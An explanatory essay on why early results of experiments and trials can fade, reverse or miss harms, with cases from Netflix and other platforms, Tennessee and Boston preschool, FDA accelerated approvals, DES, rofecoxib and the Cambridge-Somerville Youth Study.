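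However, Zhang and colleagues found that none of the variants Netflix would have launched based on the early data turned out to be significantly harmful at 63 days. They also argue that missing good variants can be acceptable. With a recall of 65%, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to get the same gains, but running two-week tests instead of two-month ones could let it run up to four times as many.

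This argument is convincing for a company with thousands of cheap ideas to test. It doesn't apply to a one-time decision, where a missed opportunity or a harmful choice can't average out against hundreds of others. The test was also fairly easy, as in California, because the 63-day average being predicted included the first 14 days.

Netflix has since used its past tests to choose better early measurements. The measurement that correlates best with the long-term goal can be a poor choice. People who watch a lot tend to keep their subscriptions, so a test group that happens to contain more of them will show both more viewing and better retention. Clickbait could also increase clicks without getting anyone to stay subscribed.

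In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) split the users in each of 123 past Netflix tests into two groups. They used one group to choose the winning variant and the other to measure how much it helped with the long-term goal, so chance differences in the first group couldn't inflate the measured gain. By this measure, a new rule for choosing winners, which Netflix adopted, would have increased the company's total gains by about 33%, although the evidence fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

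Even a good early measurement shouldn't always be the only basis for a decision. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considers tests that measure both the real goal and an early stand-in for it. The real goal should get more weight as the test gets bigger, since its main drawback is noise, which a bigger test reduces, and the stand-in should get more if effects on it have closely tracked effects on the real goal in past tests.

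### What experts at online platforms have learned

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) is the best summary of industry experience. It reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a day-long workshop. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year. An experiment typically lasts between three days and three months, but the platforms use them to make decisions whose results they care about over quarters or years.

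Most participants didn't think it was common for results to reverse sign, with an early benefit becoming a later harm or the other way round. They thought reversals are overrepresented in the published literature because they make interesting papers. Researchers at Microsoft, for instance, couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction had later become significant in the other.

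An effect's size changes over time more often than its sign. A badge feature at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. The two-month figure has the right sign, but someone using it to decide whether the extra advertising revenue is worth the lost listeners could easily make the wrong choice.

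The participants named three areas where reversals are more likely. One is "hyper-monetisation" in games, which raises revenue until players leave. Another is pricing for things like holiday stays, where early results can mislead because customers book different numbers of days ahead. The third is the quality and relevance of content, which covers most of the published examples.

In one experiment, Facebook took a random group of users and removed some of the quality signals from the formula that ranked their posts. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, and the number of items they were shown had risen by about 0.4%. After two years they were less active than others. The biggest effects came from removing the signals for clickbait and for pages that exist to show adverts.

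Other companies have seen similar patterns. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. When Facebook cut notifications down to the relevant ones, people spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into refining their searches but gradually came back less often.

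These reversals matter more than their rarity suggests because the errors all favor low-quality content, which gets more activity in the first weeks, before users lose patience with it. A platform that made every decision using one-month results could be right about nearly every test and still make its content steadily worse.

The workshop also found that a simple early measurement is often hard to improve on. For example, the best predictor of a change's effect on daily users in six months may be its effect on daily users this week. In the California job-training programme, the same approach gave nearly double the true effect, probably because the early benefit of job training fades, while many changes to an app have fairly stable effects.

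The experts were more sceptical of indices built from ordinary user records. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, researchers compared the true effects of advertising with estimates from several methods that don't use random assignment. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The experts preferred to build indices from past experiments, but said that most companies have too few long ones. An index tends to work only for experiments like the ones used to build it, so an index built from tests of notifications may mislead when a company tests a change to how it ranks posts.

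There are two reasons to be cautious about the finding that reversals are rare. The workshop's standard problem was to predict results six months ahead from seven days of data, and six months is short compared with a career or a chronic disease. The experts also acknowledged that public, systematic evidence is scarce, so the finding rests partly on their own experience.

Long-running tests aren't typical either. Teams usually stop ordinary tests early when the effects are very large in either direction, and reserve the longest tests for their most important changes. Because they are especially quick to end tests that look bad, they have little evidence on whether an early harm would have turned into a later benefit. If YouTube had stopped its test after three weeks, it would not have learned that watch time recovered.

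A surrogate index works best for an action that happens once and affects later results only through what was measured early. But a new ranking formula, or an agent that continues to hire people, keeps acting for as long as it stays in place. Its effects in the second year may come from what it does that year, which no measurement in the first month can capture.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". They think even a few are very valuable, because a company can use them to find out how far to trust its short-term experiments.

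### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

Medicine has a formal system for acting on early measurements and checking them later. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to give accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions that lack good treatments. The maker must show that the drug affects a surrogate, such as a scan or laboratory test, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial after the drug goes on sale.

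We lack much of the evidence that accelerated approval should produce about how often surrogates are right. According to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, nearly half of the drug uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. The studies behind the approvals can't settle the question either, because they are often small and lack a comparison group.

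So many trials are unfinished that nobody can say with much confidence what share of these drugs help patients live longer or better. Suppose the FDA approves 100 uses, 50 have a completed trial, and 30 of those trials confirm a benefit. The success rate is 60% among the completed trials, but the true rate across all 100 uses could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The unfinished trials may have a lower success rate than the completed ones, because a company that already sells a drug has little reason to hurry a trial it expects to fail.

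*Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* covers approvals from January 2006 to January 2025. Nearly half of the trials relied on surrogates instead of survival. Only 24.3% of the trials showed a substantial benefit on a European scale for rating cancer treatments. That figure includes trials that measured survival directly, so it isn't a success rate for surrogates. In trials where survival was a main outcome, the typical gain was only 2.1 months.

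If a drug shrinks tumours and extends life by two months, side effects that the surrogate doesn't capture could easily cancel out the benefit. Gains this small also take large trials to confirm. Netflix could check all 200 of its tests because it ran each one for 63 days, whatever the early data showed. The FDA, by contrast, lets patients have a drug before the final result is in, which may save some lives, but it then depends on the maker to finish the trial.

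## How often do good early results fade or reverse?

When a later trial contradicts an early one, people say the finding has reversed, which can mean any of three things. The early finding may never have been true. A real effect may have shrunk over time, which researchers call fadeout. Or a real effect may have changed sign, so that people who gained at first ended up worse off.

It can be hard to tell whether an early gain was real and faded or was only luck. Suppose pupils in a reading programme are 0.2 SD ahead of a comparison group after one year and level with it after five. Following the same pupils for longer won't show which happened. Evaluators would have to run the programme again with new pupils and test them after one year. If the gain reappears, the first one was probably real.

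Medicine has many examples of findings that were never true, and the gains from early education almost always fade. Early gains seem to turn into harms less often, as is also the case on online platforms, but one of the best trials in education found such a reversal.

### Early findings that were never true

Suppose researchers test 1,000 programmes, of which 100 work. Each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a programme that works and a 5% chance of passing one that doesn't.

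| | Programme works | Programme doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| **Trial finds a benefit** | 80 | 45 |
| **Trial finds no benefit** | 20 | 855 |

Of the 125 programmes that pass the trials, 45 (36%) have no effect. When later studies show this, the benefits will seem to have disappeared, even though these programmes never had any.

The percentage depends heavily on how many programmes worked. If 500 of the 1,000 worked, 400 good programmes and 25 useless ones would pass the trials, so only 6% of the successes would be false. If only 100 worked, and the trials were so small that they had a 20% chance of detecting each one, 20 good programmes and 45 useless ones would pass, so 69% of the successes would be false.

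A second trial can identify most of the false successes, but some programmes that work will fail it. If researchers retest the 125 successes by the original standard, 64 of the 80 good programmes will pass again, along with about two of the 45 useless ones. Nearly every programme that passes twice works. But 16 of the 59 that fail the second time also work, so more than a quarter of these apparent reversals would be wrong.

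Early results can also overstate a real effect, especially if a trial stops early because the treatment looks good. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 SD, and the monitoring board checks the results when each group has 100 people. The standard error is then 0.14 SD, so if the board stops the trial only when the estimate is at least two standard errors above zero, the estimate must be at least 0.28 SD. Any trial that stops for benefit at that point therefore overstates the effect by at least 40%. About 28% of trials would stop, and their average estimate would be 0.37 SD.

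Boards usually demand stronger evidence at an early look. This makes false alarms rarer but worsens the exaggeration when a trial stops early. If the board requires an estimate at least three standard errors above zero, the estimate has to reach 0.42 SD, more than double the true effect.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that didn't. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. So where the other trials found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, the stopped trials would typically find a cut of about 43%. A hospital that adopted the treatment because of a stopped trial would see a smaller benefit than it expected, and might wrongly conclude that the effect had faded.

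### Counting reversals in medicine

*Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) looked at 49 famous clinical studies, 45 of which had reported that a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven of those 45 findings, found weaker effects for another seven and confirmed 20. The remaining 11 had gone largely unchallenged. So 31% of the findings were contradicted or had weaker effects on retesting, or 41% of those that researchers had properly retested. This was much less common for randomised trials (nine of 39) than for other designs (five of six).

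The rate depends even more on the choice of denominator in *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), which reviewed ten years of articles in the New England Journal of Medicine and found 146 that overturned an established medical practice. Those 146 are 7% of all 2,044 original articles, 11% of the 1,344 about a medical practice, and 40% of the 363 that tested an established practice. Another 138 articles confirmed the practice they tested.

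The largest of these counts is in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), which covers more than 3,000 trials. The 396 reversals are about 13% of those trials. But many of the trials tested new treatments, so they could not have reversed an established practice.

These percentages don't give the chance that a particular finding is wrong. Researchers are more likely to test an established practice if they already doubt it, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Famous studies are unusual too, because exaggerated results attract more attention. Many of the overturned practices had never passed a good trial. For example, doctors adopted hormone therapy for heart protection because of observational evidence, so its failure shows little about how often randomised trials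 give misleading results.

Researchers would have to pick early findings at random and retest all of them to properly estimate how often such findings fade or reverse. Netflix came close when it compared early and late results across 200 of its own tests. The medical counts mostly compare one study with another, so they are also a poor guide to how often a real benefit later disappears. Measuring that requires a trial that follows the same people for years.

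### The Tennessee pre-kindergarten trial

Tennessee runs a pre-kindergarten (pre-K) programme for four-year-olds from low-income families. It offers at least five and a half hours of teaching a day, in classes of no more than 20 with a licensed teacher. In 2009 and 2010, researchers from Vanderbilt University worked with 79 sites that had more applicants than places and offered the places at random. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior*, followed 2,990 of the applicants through sixth grade, when they were about 12. Of these children, 1,852 had received an offer and 1,138 had gone on a waiting list.

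The early results were good. The researchers tested 1,076 of the children, with their parents' consent. At the end of the pre-K year, those who had attended were 0.32 standard deviations ahead of those who had not on a combined measure of literacy, language and mathematics, according to *Expectations of sustained effects from scaled up pre-K*, a Brookings article by two of the researchers, Dale Farran and Mark Lipsey. Kindergarten teachers also rated the children who had attended as better prepared.

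By the end of kindergarten, the other children had caught up with the pre-K children. In the spring of first grade, teachers rated the pre-K children as less well prepared and more negative about school. The pre-K children's test scores fell behind a year later. The first-grade ratings could have served as an early warning, but they would have been easy to dismiss because second- and third-grade teachers saw no such difference.

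The state's own tests begin in third grade. Negative numbers mean that the children with an offer of pre-K did worse.

| Subject | Third grade (SD) | Sixth grade (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or English | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| Science | −0.10 | −0.13 |

All of these differences except the one in third-grade reading are statistically significant. They also understate the effect of attending, because 13% of the children with an offer didn't enrol and 34% of those on the waiting list got in. For children who attended, Durkin and colleagues estimated effects nearly twice as large, including −0.33 SD in sixth-grade mathematics.

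Other outcomes were worse too. In sixth grade, 11.7% of the children with an offer were receiving special education, compared with 8.4% of the others. Schools had recorded at least one rule violation since kindergarten for 23.1% of the children with an offer and 18.5% of the others, and at least one major offence, such as fighting or theft, for 13.7% and 10.9%. Their attendance was also slightly lower than that of the children without an offer. The two groups were about equally likely to have repeated a year, although supporters of pre-K had expected it to reduce both repeated years and special education.

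The effect seems to have really changed from positive to negative. Studies of other state programmes almost always find early gains, so the first result was probably not due to chance. The early and late results come from different samples, but Durkin and colleagues also found lower sixth-grade scores among the children they had tested directly, by 0.11 SD in mathematics.

### Was the harm real?

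The statistical evidence for harm was modest at first. *A Reanalysis of Impacts of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program*, by Watts, Duncan and Rivas, found that the third-grade effects on test scores were negative but generally not statistically significant, and that the effects on behaviour were largely null. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials of social programmes, adjusted the third-grade results for the number of outcomes tested. After the adjustment, the mathematics result was still significant, while the science result narrowly missed the usual threshold.

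The sixth-grade results strengthened the case much more for test scores than for some other outcomes. When Durkin and colleagues filled in missing records with estimates, the effects on special education and major offences shrank and were no longer statistically significant, while the effects on test scores barely changed.

Durkin and colleagues also published a correction. In two supplementary tables, they had reversed the coding of the variable for who received an offer, which flipped the direction of the reported effects. The correction didn't alter the main results, including the effects' change of sign, because those tables only reported extra checks. The sizes and p-values in the tables were right.

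Critics mostly accepted the numbers but questioned whether they applied to other programmes. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, noted that Tennessee spent $4,524 per child in 2009, while some programmes with good results spent almost $15,000. It also cited a 2014 study that rated 85% of Tennessee's classrooms below "good". Steve Barnett, director of the National Institute for Early Education Research, told the outlet that nobody knew why the scores had fallen and that it was inappropriate to generalise to other states.

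Farran and Lipsey had answered similar criticisms of the earlier results. Tennessee's programme met nine of the ten quality benchmarks set by Barnett's institute, and its classroom ratings were almost identical to those in Boston's admired programme. Brookings reports that its early gains were also similar to those of other programmes. Farran and Lipsey argued that the children would not have gained so much in the first year if the teaching had been unusually bad.

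Tennessee's programme looked normal on the benchmarks, the classroom ratings and the first-year test scores, which is a good reply to the claim that it was unusually poor. Barnett responded that the benchmarks are only minimum standards, and that quality on paper differs from quality in practice. If so, officials had no easy way to spot a harmful programme.

Durkin and colleagues had the only randomised trial of a statewide programme, so nobody knows how many other states would find the same thing. This reversal was also hard to publish. In a comment for Straight Talk on Evidence, Farran and Lipsey wrote that pre-K advocates had reviewed their first submission and repeated, word for word, criticisms from the advocates' own blogs. The experts on online platforms, by contrast, thought that reversals get published too easily.

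The Vanderbilt researchers have continued to follow the children. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* describes a follow-up that ended in June 2025 and collected data on graduation and college entrance tests, but the only publication it lists is the sixth-grade paper. It is important to know whether the children with lower scores were also less likely to finish school, because Boston's experience shows that test scores can be a poor guide to graduation.

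### Benefits that appeared late

Boston's public preschools also had more applicants than places, and the city used a lottery to choose among applicants with equal priority. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2023) followed more than 4,000 four-year-olds who applied between 1997 and 2003. It found that preschool had no significant effect on state test scores at any point from third to tenth grade, or on behaviour in middle school.

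But preschool raised the share of children who later finished high school by 6 percentage points. It raised the share who went straight to college by 8.3 points, from a base of 46%. In high school, the children who had attended were also less likely to be suspended or to spend time in juvenile detention, and a combined measure of discipline improved by 0.17 standard deviations.

Children who entered the programme in later years made early gains in academic and other skills, but they had no detectable advantage in test scores in elementary school. Gray-Lobe and colleagues think the children may have kept gains that the tests didn't measure, such as better behaviour. This is plausible, since behaviour improved in high school and test scores didn't. But the behaviour gap appeared only about ten years after preschool, so an evaluator who measured behaviour in middle school would have missed it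 too.

The Moving to Opportunity experiment shows another way to miss a benefit. Between 1994 and 1998, it enrolled 4,604 low-income American families in public housing and randomly offered some of them vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Ten to fifteen years later, adults who had moved with a voucher were healthier and happier, but researchers found no consistent effect on the adults' economic self-sufficiency or the children's schooling.

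*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) then used tax records to follow the children into adulthood. Those who moved before age 13 were more likely to go to college and less likely to become single parents. In their mid-twenties they earned about 31% more than similar children whose families got no voucher. Those who moved as teenagers did slightly worse than their comparison group.

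The earlier evaluators could not have found the gain in earnings, because the children who benefited were too young. Ten to fifteen years after the move, a child who had moved at 15 was between 25 and 30, but one who had moved at five was between 15 and 20. The first children to have adult earnings were those who hadn't benefited. According to the research group Opportunity Insights, the gains declined steadily with the child's age at the time of the move, so evaluators had to wait longest for the earnings of the children who gained most.

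Large observational studies can cover long periods more cheaply, but they reintroduce confounding. *New 20-year study proves pre-K impacts a child's academic future* (Arean, 2026) reports that in a study of 400,000 pupils in the Miami area, those who had attended public pre-K did better through high school than those who had been in home-based childcare. But families who find a place in public pre-K may differ in other ways that help their children at school.

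### Cash payments and infants' brains

A more recent trial has produced a promising early result but, so far, no later ones. In 2018 and 2019, Baby's First Years randomly assigned 1,000 low-income American mothers of newborns to receive either $333 or $20 a month. *The impact of a poverty reduction intervention on infant brain activity* (Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues, 2022) reported that, at age one, children whose mothers received the larger payments had more high-frequency brain activity, which earlier studies had linked to better language and thinking skills.

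The pandemic had cut short the home visits, so the researchers had recordings from only 435 infants. By the rule for trial sizes, a comparison that small can usually detect only effects of 0.27 SD or more, and these differences were about 0.2 SD. The differences were also not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

The difference had not led to measurable benefits by age four. *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development at Four Years of Age* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) found that the cash transfers had no significant effects on language, self-control and planning, behaviour problems or high-frequency brain activity.

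The first finding may have been luck, which would be unsurprising with so few infants, or it may have been a real effect that faded. The payments may also have benefits that appear only when the children are older, as the benefits of preschool did in Boston. The four-year results make delayed benefits less likely but can't rule them out. A new trial that measured one-year-olds could distinguish luck from fadeout, but it would need about 800 infants to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD.

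### Why real gains fade

The simplest explanation for fadeout is that the comparison group catches up. Much of what children learn in pre-K has a ceiling. A child who knows 20 letters of the alphabet is well ahead of one who knows ten, but a year later both will probably know all 26, and the first child will have lost the lead without forgetting anything. Durkin and colleagues report that children who miss pre-K typically learn these basic skills during kindergarten or soon after. In Tennessee, the children who had attended pre-K lost their lead over the same period.

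Some fadeout may also come from how researchers measure effects. Children's abilities vary more as they get older, so the same gain in points becomes a smaller effect size.

Another explanation is that later schooling doesn't build on the gain. If a kindergarten teacher spends the autumn on the alphabet, children who already know it may learn little and get bored. In Tennessee, pre-K raised third-grade scores for the 12% of children who went on to better schools with better teachers. This evidence is only suggestive, because the group is small and the children weren't randomly assigned to those schools. Children offered pre-K and those on the waiting list went to schools of similar quality on average, so worse schools can't explain why their scores diverged.

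The programme may also have taught skills that were too narrow. Durkin and colleagues cite research arguing that benefits last only if a programme teaches skills that are fundamental, that teaching can improve, and that children wouldn't have learned anyway. Letter names can be taught, but children would have learned them anyway. Vocabulary, reasoning and attention are better candidates, but researchers know less about how to teach them in a classroom.

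There is some evidence that broader skills can have lasting benefits. *Building social and emotional skills in preschool improved life for young adults* (Wagner, 2026) describes an American preschool programme that added lessons in friendship, solving social problems and language. Eighteen years later, its former pupils reported less loneliness, fewer symptoms of depression and almost two more healthy days a month than people who had attended the standard version. These outcomes are self-reported, so they don't show whether the programme also affected school results or earnings.

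None of these explanations accounts for a gain that turns into a loss. If the other children merely caught up, the difference should shrink to zero and stay there, so something else must have pushed the Tennessee children behind.

Special education referrals can explain only a small part of the loss. The suggestion is that pre-K teachers referred some children who were only developing slowly and would have caught up, and that schools may then have expected less of them. The two groups' special education rates differed by only 3.3 percentage points. Even if the label had lowered each extra child's mathematics score by a full SD, the average would have fallen by only 0.03 SD, less than a fifth of the actual gap.

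Durkin and colleagues also suggest that in a class of 20 four-year-olds, adults have to control behaviour so closely that children get less practice at controlling their own. Among the families they interviewed, 63% of the children who missed pre-K were at home with a parent, relative or other carer, who may have given them more individual attention. This explanation would fit the higher rate of rule violations, but nobody has tested it directly, and it is hard to reconcile with Boston, where preschool improved discipline in the long run.

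### The verdict after one, three and ten years

An evaluator of pre-K in Tennessee would have called it a success after one year and might have recommended opening more classrooms. After three years, when the children were finishing first grade, the evaluator would have reported that the benefit had disappeared. By year ten, when the sixth-grade results were available, the evaluator would have concluded that the programme did harm.

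In Boston, an evaluator would probably have been pleased after one year, judging by the early gains of later pupils. After three years, the evaluator would have had no state test scores to look at. After ten years, when the children were in eighth grade, the evaluator would have found no benefit in test scores or behaviour and could reasonably have recommended closing the programme. A few years later, the children were finishing high school and going to college at higher rates.

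Later evaluations aren't always more accurate. In Boston, someone judging the program after one year would have been closer to the truth than someone judging it after ten. Gray-Lobe and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that immediate gains in test scores may predict adult outcomes better than later scores do. If that holds in Tennessee, the children may do better as adults than their sixth-grade results suggest. Their discipline records are a reason for doubt, because in Boston better discipline accompanied the later benefits.

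Tennessee also couldn't pause the programme while it waited for the study's results. It enrolled about 18,000 children a year, or roughly 200,000 more by January 2022, when Durkin and colleagues published the sixth-grade results. By then the state had spent several years changing how its classrooms worked, and an official told The Hechinger Report that the study no longer described the current programme.

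## Why are harms often found later than benefits?

People take an action because they expect a particular benefit, so they know before they start what to measure and roughly when to look. They can't list the possible harms in the same way. The harm from a medical treatment, for example, may affect one person in a thousand, take twenty years to appear, fall on someone who never took the treatment, or involve something that nobody recorded. Similarly, a company that hands its hiring to an agent will have detailed files on the people it hired, and almost nothing on what became of the good applicants it turned away.

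Evaluators also choose a trial's size to detect the benefit, and a trial of that size can be far too small to reveal a serious harm. Suppose a new painkiller works for 60% of patients and the old one for 40%. By the usual standard, a trial needs about 100 people per group to detect the difference. If the new drug also raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 2%, detecting that takes more than 2,000 people per group, followed for a year. If it doubles a risk of 1 in 1,000, the trial needs more than 20,000 per group.

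### No cases among 1,500 people

Researchers sometimes call a treatment safe because nobody in the trial came to harm. How reassuring this is depends on how many people they watched. If the treatment harms each person with probability r, the chance that all n people escape is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that would still produce no cases 5% of the time, set

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

If a harm has not occurred in any of n people, and n is more than about 30, the highest risk compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the surgeons had reported damage to a major blood vessel that led to a patient's death or the loss of a limb. Their results were still compatible with a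 risk as high as 0.4% in the largest series and 12% in the smallest.

The same arithmetic applies to new drugs. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening. Under this guideline, about 1,500 people should take such a drug before it is approved, including those who take it only briefly. Between 300 and 600 of them should take it for six months, and 100 for a year.

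| People watched | Time on the drug | Highest risk if nobody is harmed | Cases this would mean among a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Any length | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| 600 | Six months | 1 in 200 | 5,000 |
| 100 | One year | 1 in 33 | 30,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk may be zero. But if a drug destroys the liver of one user in 500, there is a 5% chance that a trial of 1,500 people will have no cases, and the drug could then harm 2,000 of its first million users.

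Under the guidance, testing before approval isn't expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The guidance calls for larger or longer studies in certain cases, such as when animal tests or a similar drug have raised a concern, or when the evidence of benefit rests on a surrogate. This is a sensible use of limited money, but it helps least with harms that nobody has reason to expect.

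The rule of three also assumes that researchers can tell when the drug has caused a case of harm. That is unrealistic when the same harm also happens to people who don't take the drug. If 1 in 500 people of a certain age have a stroke each year, about three people in a year-long trial of 1,500 would have one without the drug. If the drug doubled the risk, about six would, but there would be six or more strokes about 8% of the time even if the drug had no effect. The rule also doesn't cover harms that appear after the trial ends.

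### Diethylstilbestrol and the next generation

Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of estrogen, to prevent miscarriage and other complications of pregnancy. More than two million American women took it, according to *In Utero Exposure to Diethylstilbestrol and Blood DNA Methylation in Women*. A doctor could find out within nine months whether a patient had miscarried.

The harm from DES appeared in the daughters of women who had taken it while pregnant. In the 1960s, doctors found a cluster of women aged 15 to 22 with an unusual vaginal cancer. This was surprising because vaginal cancer is rare, usually of a different type, and mostly affects women over 50, as *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab* explains. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) recounts that Herbst and colleagues linked the cancers in 1971 to DES taken in the first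 16 weeks of pregnancy. The drug left the American market that year, 33 years after doctors began to prescribe it in pregnancy. Some other countries kept using it into the 1980s.

These cancers occurred in the daughters, so a trial could have followed every mother for the rest of her life without finding them. Even a trial that followed the daughters might have missed them. By one estimate, about one exposed daughter in 750 developed the disease, so researchers who followed 1,500 of them to adulthood would have expected two cases and had a 14% chance of seeing none. Doctors made the connection because this cancer is so rare in teenagers that a few patients were enough to make them look for a cause.

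Researchers have since linked exposure to DES before birth with infertility, early menopause and breast cancer. Many women who were never exposed to DES also have these problems, so a few extra cases in a clinic would not have stood out. If DES had caused only these harms, doctors might have taken much longer to suspect it. The account of its effects is still incomplete. One review of 420 cases of the vaginal cancer found a small second peak at age 42, and *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero* (Titus, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) reports on the grandchildren of the women who took the drug.

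Doctors could have prevented much of this harm without foreseeing it, because clinical trials in the 1950s had failed to show that DES reduced miscarriages. A drug with no benefit isn't worth even an unknown risk, but doctors kept prescribing DES for more than a decade.

### Rofecoxib and a common event

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) from May 1999 to September 2004, and more than 80 million people took it. As intended, it caused fewer stomach problems than older painkillers.

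An early trial, VIGOR, compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller. Karha and Topol report that the rate of cardiovascular events was 2.38 times as high with rofecoxib. But the trial had no placebo group, and naproxen may help prevent blood clots, so the comparison couldn't show whether rofecoxib was damaging people's hearts or naproxen was protecting them. In 2002 the FDA had the possible risk added to the drug's label. Conclusive evidence from large enough trials was still lacking, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*.

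Evidence that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes came from a trial testing whether the drug could also stop growths called polyps from returning in the bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 2,586 patients were randomly assigned to three years of rofecoxib or a placebo. In the rofecoxib group, 46 patients had a heart attack, stroke or other confirmed event involving a blood clot, compared with 26 on placebo. The trial stopped on 30 September 2004, two months early, and Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew the drug. Ten people had died in each group, so a trial that counted only deaths would have missed the harm.

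On these figures, rofecoxib caused roughly one extra event a year for every 140 people taking it. This risk is much larger than the one-in-750 chance of cancer among the daughters exposed to DES, but it was harder to notice. When a 74-year-old has a heart attack, few doctors will suspect the painkiller, just as few suspected the arrhythmia drugs when a heart patient died. Regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein et al., 2026) cites estimates that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported, and describes such reporting systems as especially poor at detecting common events.

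Researchers then tested whether British medical records could have revealed rofecoxib's harm sooner. They checked whether users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure were more likely to have been taking the drug in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. This method could have detected the danger two years after the drug went on sale. A more traditional comparison, between users who had such an event and similar users who hadn't, would have needed three years.

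Two years is probably optimistic, because Moslemzadeh and colleagues already knew which drug and which harm to look for, while a regulator in 2001 would have been watching hundreds of drugs for thousands of possible harms. They also acknowledge that their faster method overstates a drug's risk while its use is growing. It put the risk at nearly four times normal after two years but at 1.83 times over the whole period, and the traditional comparison put it at 1.18 times. Better evidence was available at the time, though. Pooling all of Merck's placebo-controlled trials would have revealed a 35% higher rate of deaths and clot-related events by June 2001, at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

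Rofecoxib may have started causing heart attacks early in treatment, long before anyone could prove it. Bresalier and colleagues reported that the risk rose only after 18 months of treatment, which implied that shorter courses were safe. But the trial's two groups had only 72 confirmed events between them, too few to show clearly when the difference began. The New England Journal of Medicine later corrected the paper, and its statistical consultant thought nobody could conclude from the data that a shorter course was safe (NEJM, 2006). The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found that the data fitted an early rise in risk that lasted for a year after patients stopped the drug.

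It is very uncertain how many heart attacks, strokes and similar events the drug caused. Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimated 1.3 million worldwide by applying the trial's excess of 16 per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users. The true number could be much lower, because the trial's patients took the drug every day for more than two years on average, while many of the 80 million presumably took it for a few weeks for back pain.

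### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

In the 1930s Richard Cabot, a Harvard physician, set up the first randomised trial of a crime prevention programme. Its staff put 650 boys from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, into pairs of similar boys, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years*). The counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to summer camp and advised their families. Wartime shortages cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942 and ended the programme in 1945.

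Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. Between 1975 and 1979, when the men were about 47, the criminologist Joan McCord traced them again. Those who had been given a counsellor were more likely to have committed at least two crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, and to have high blood pressure or heart trouble. They had less prestigious jobs, and more of them had died before the age of 35.

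The earlier follow-ups had looked mainly at crime, and came too soon to measure much else. In 1948 the typical participant was about 19, too young for a study of his career or heart disease. Asking the men wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Many of them said the programme had helped them, and they may well have had happy memories of the trips and the attention. But none of them knew how his life would have gone without a counsellor, just as METR's programmers didn't know how long their tasks would have taken without AI.

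There are good reasons to be cautious about McCord's result. A follow-up that compares many outcomes will find some differences by chance, although the significant ones here were all in the same direction. The groups weren't perfectly matched, since 31% of the boys with counsellors had an absent father, compared with 23% of the others. A rule that kept brothers in the same group also overrode the coin toss for 40 boys. Nobody has established how friendly visits could have damaged the boys' health decades later. One suggestion is that difficult boys met at the summer camps and encouraged each other's bad behaviour.

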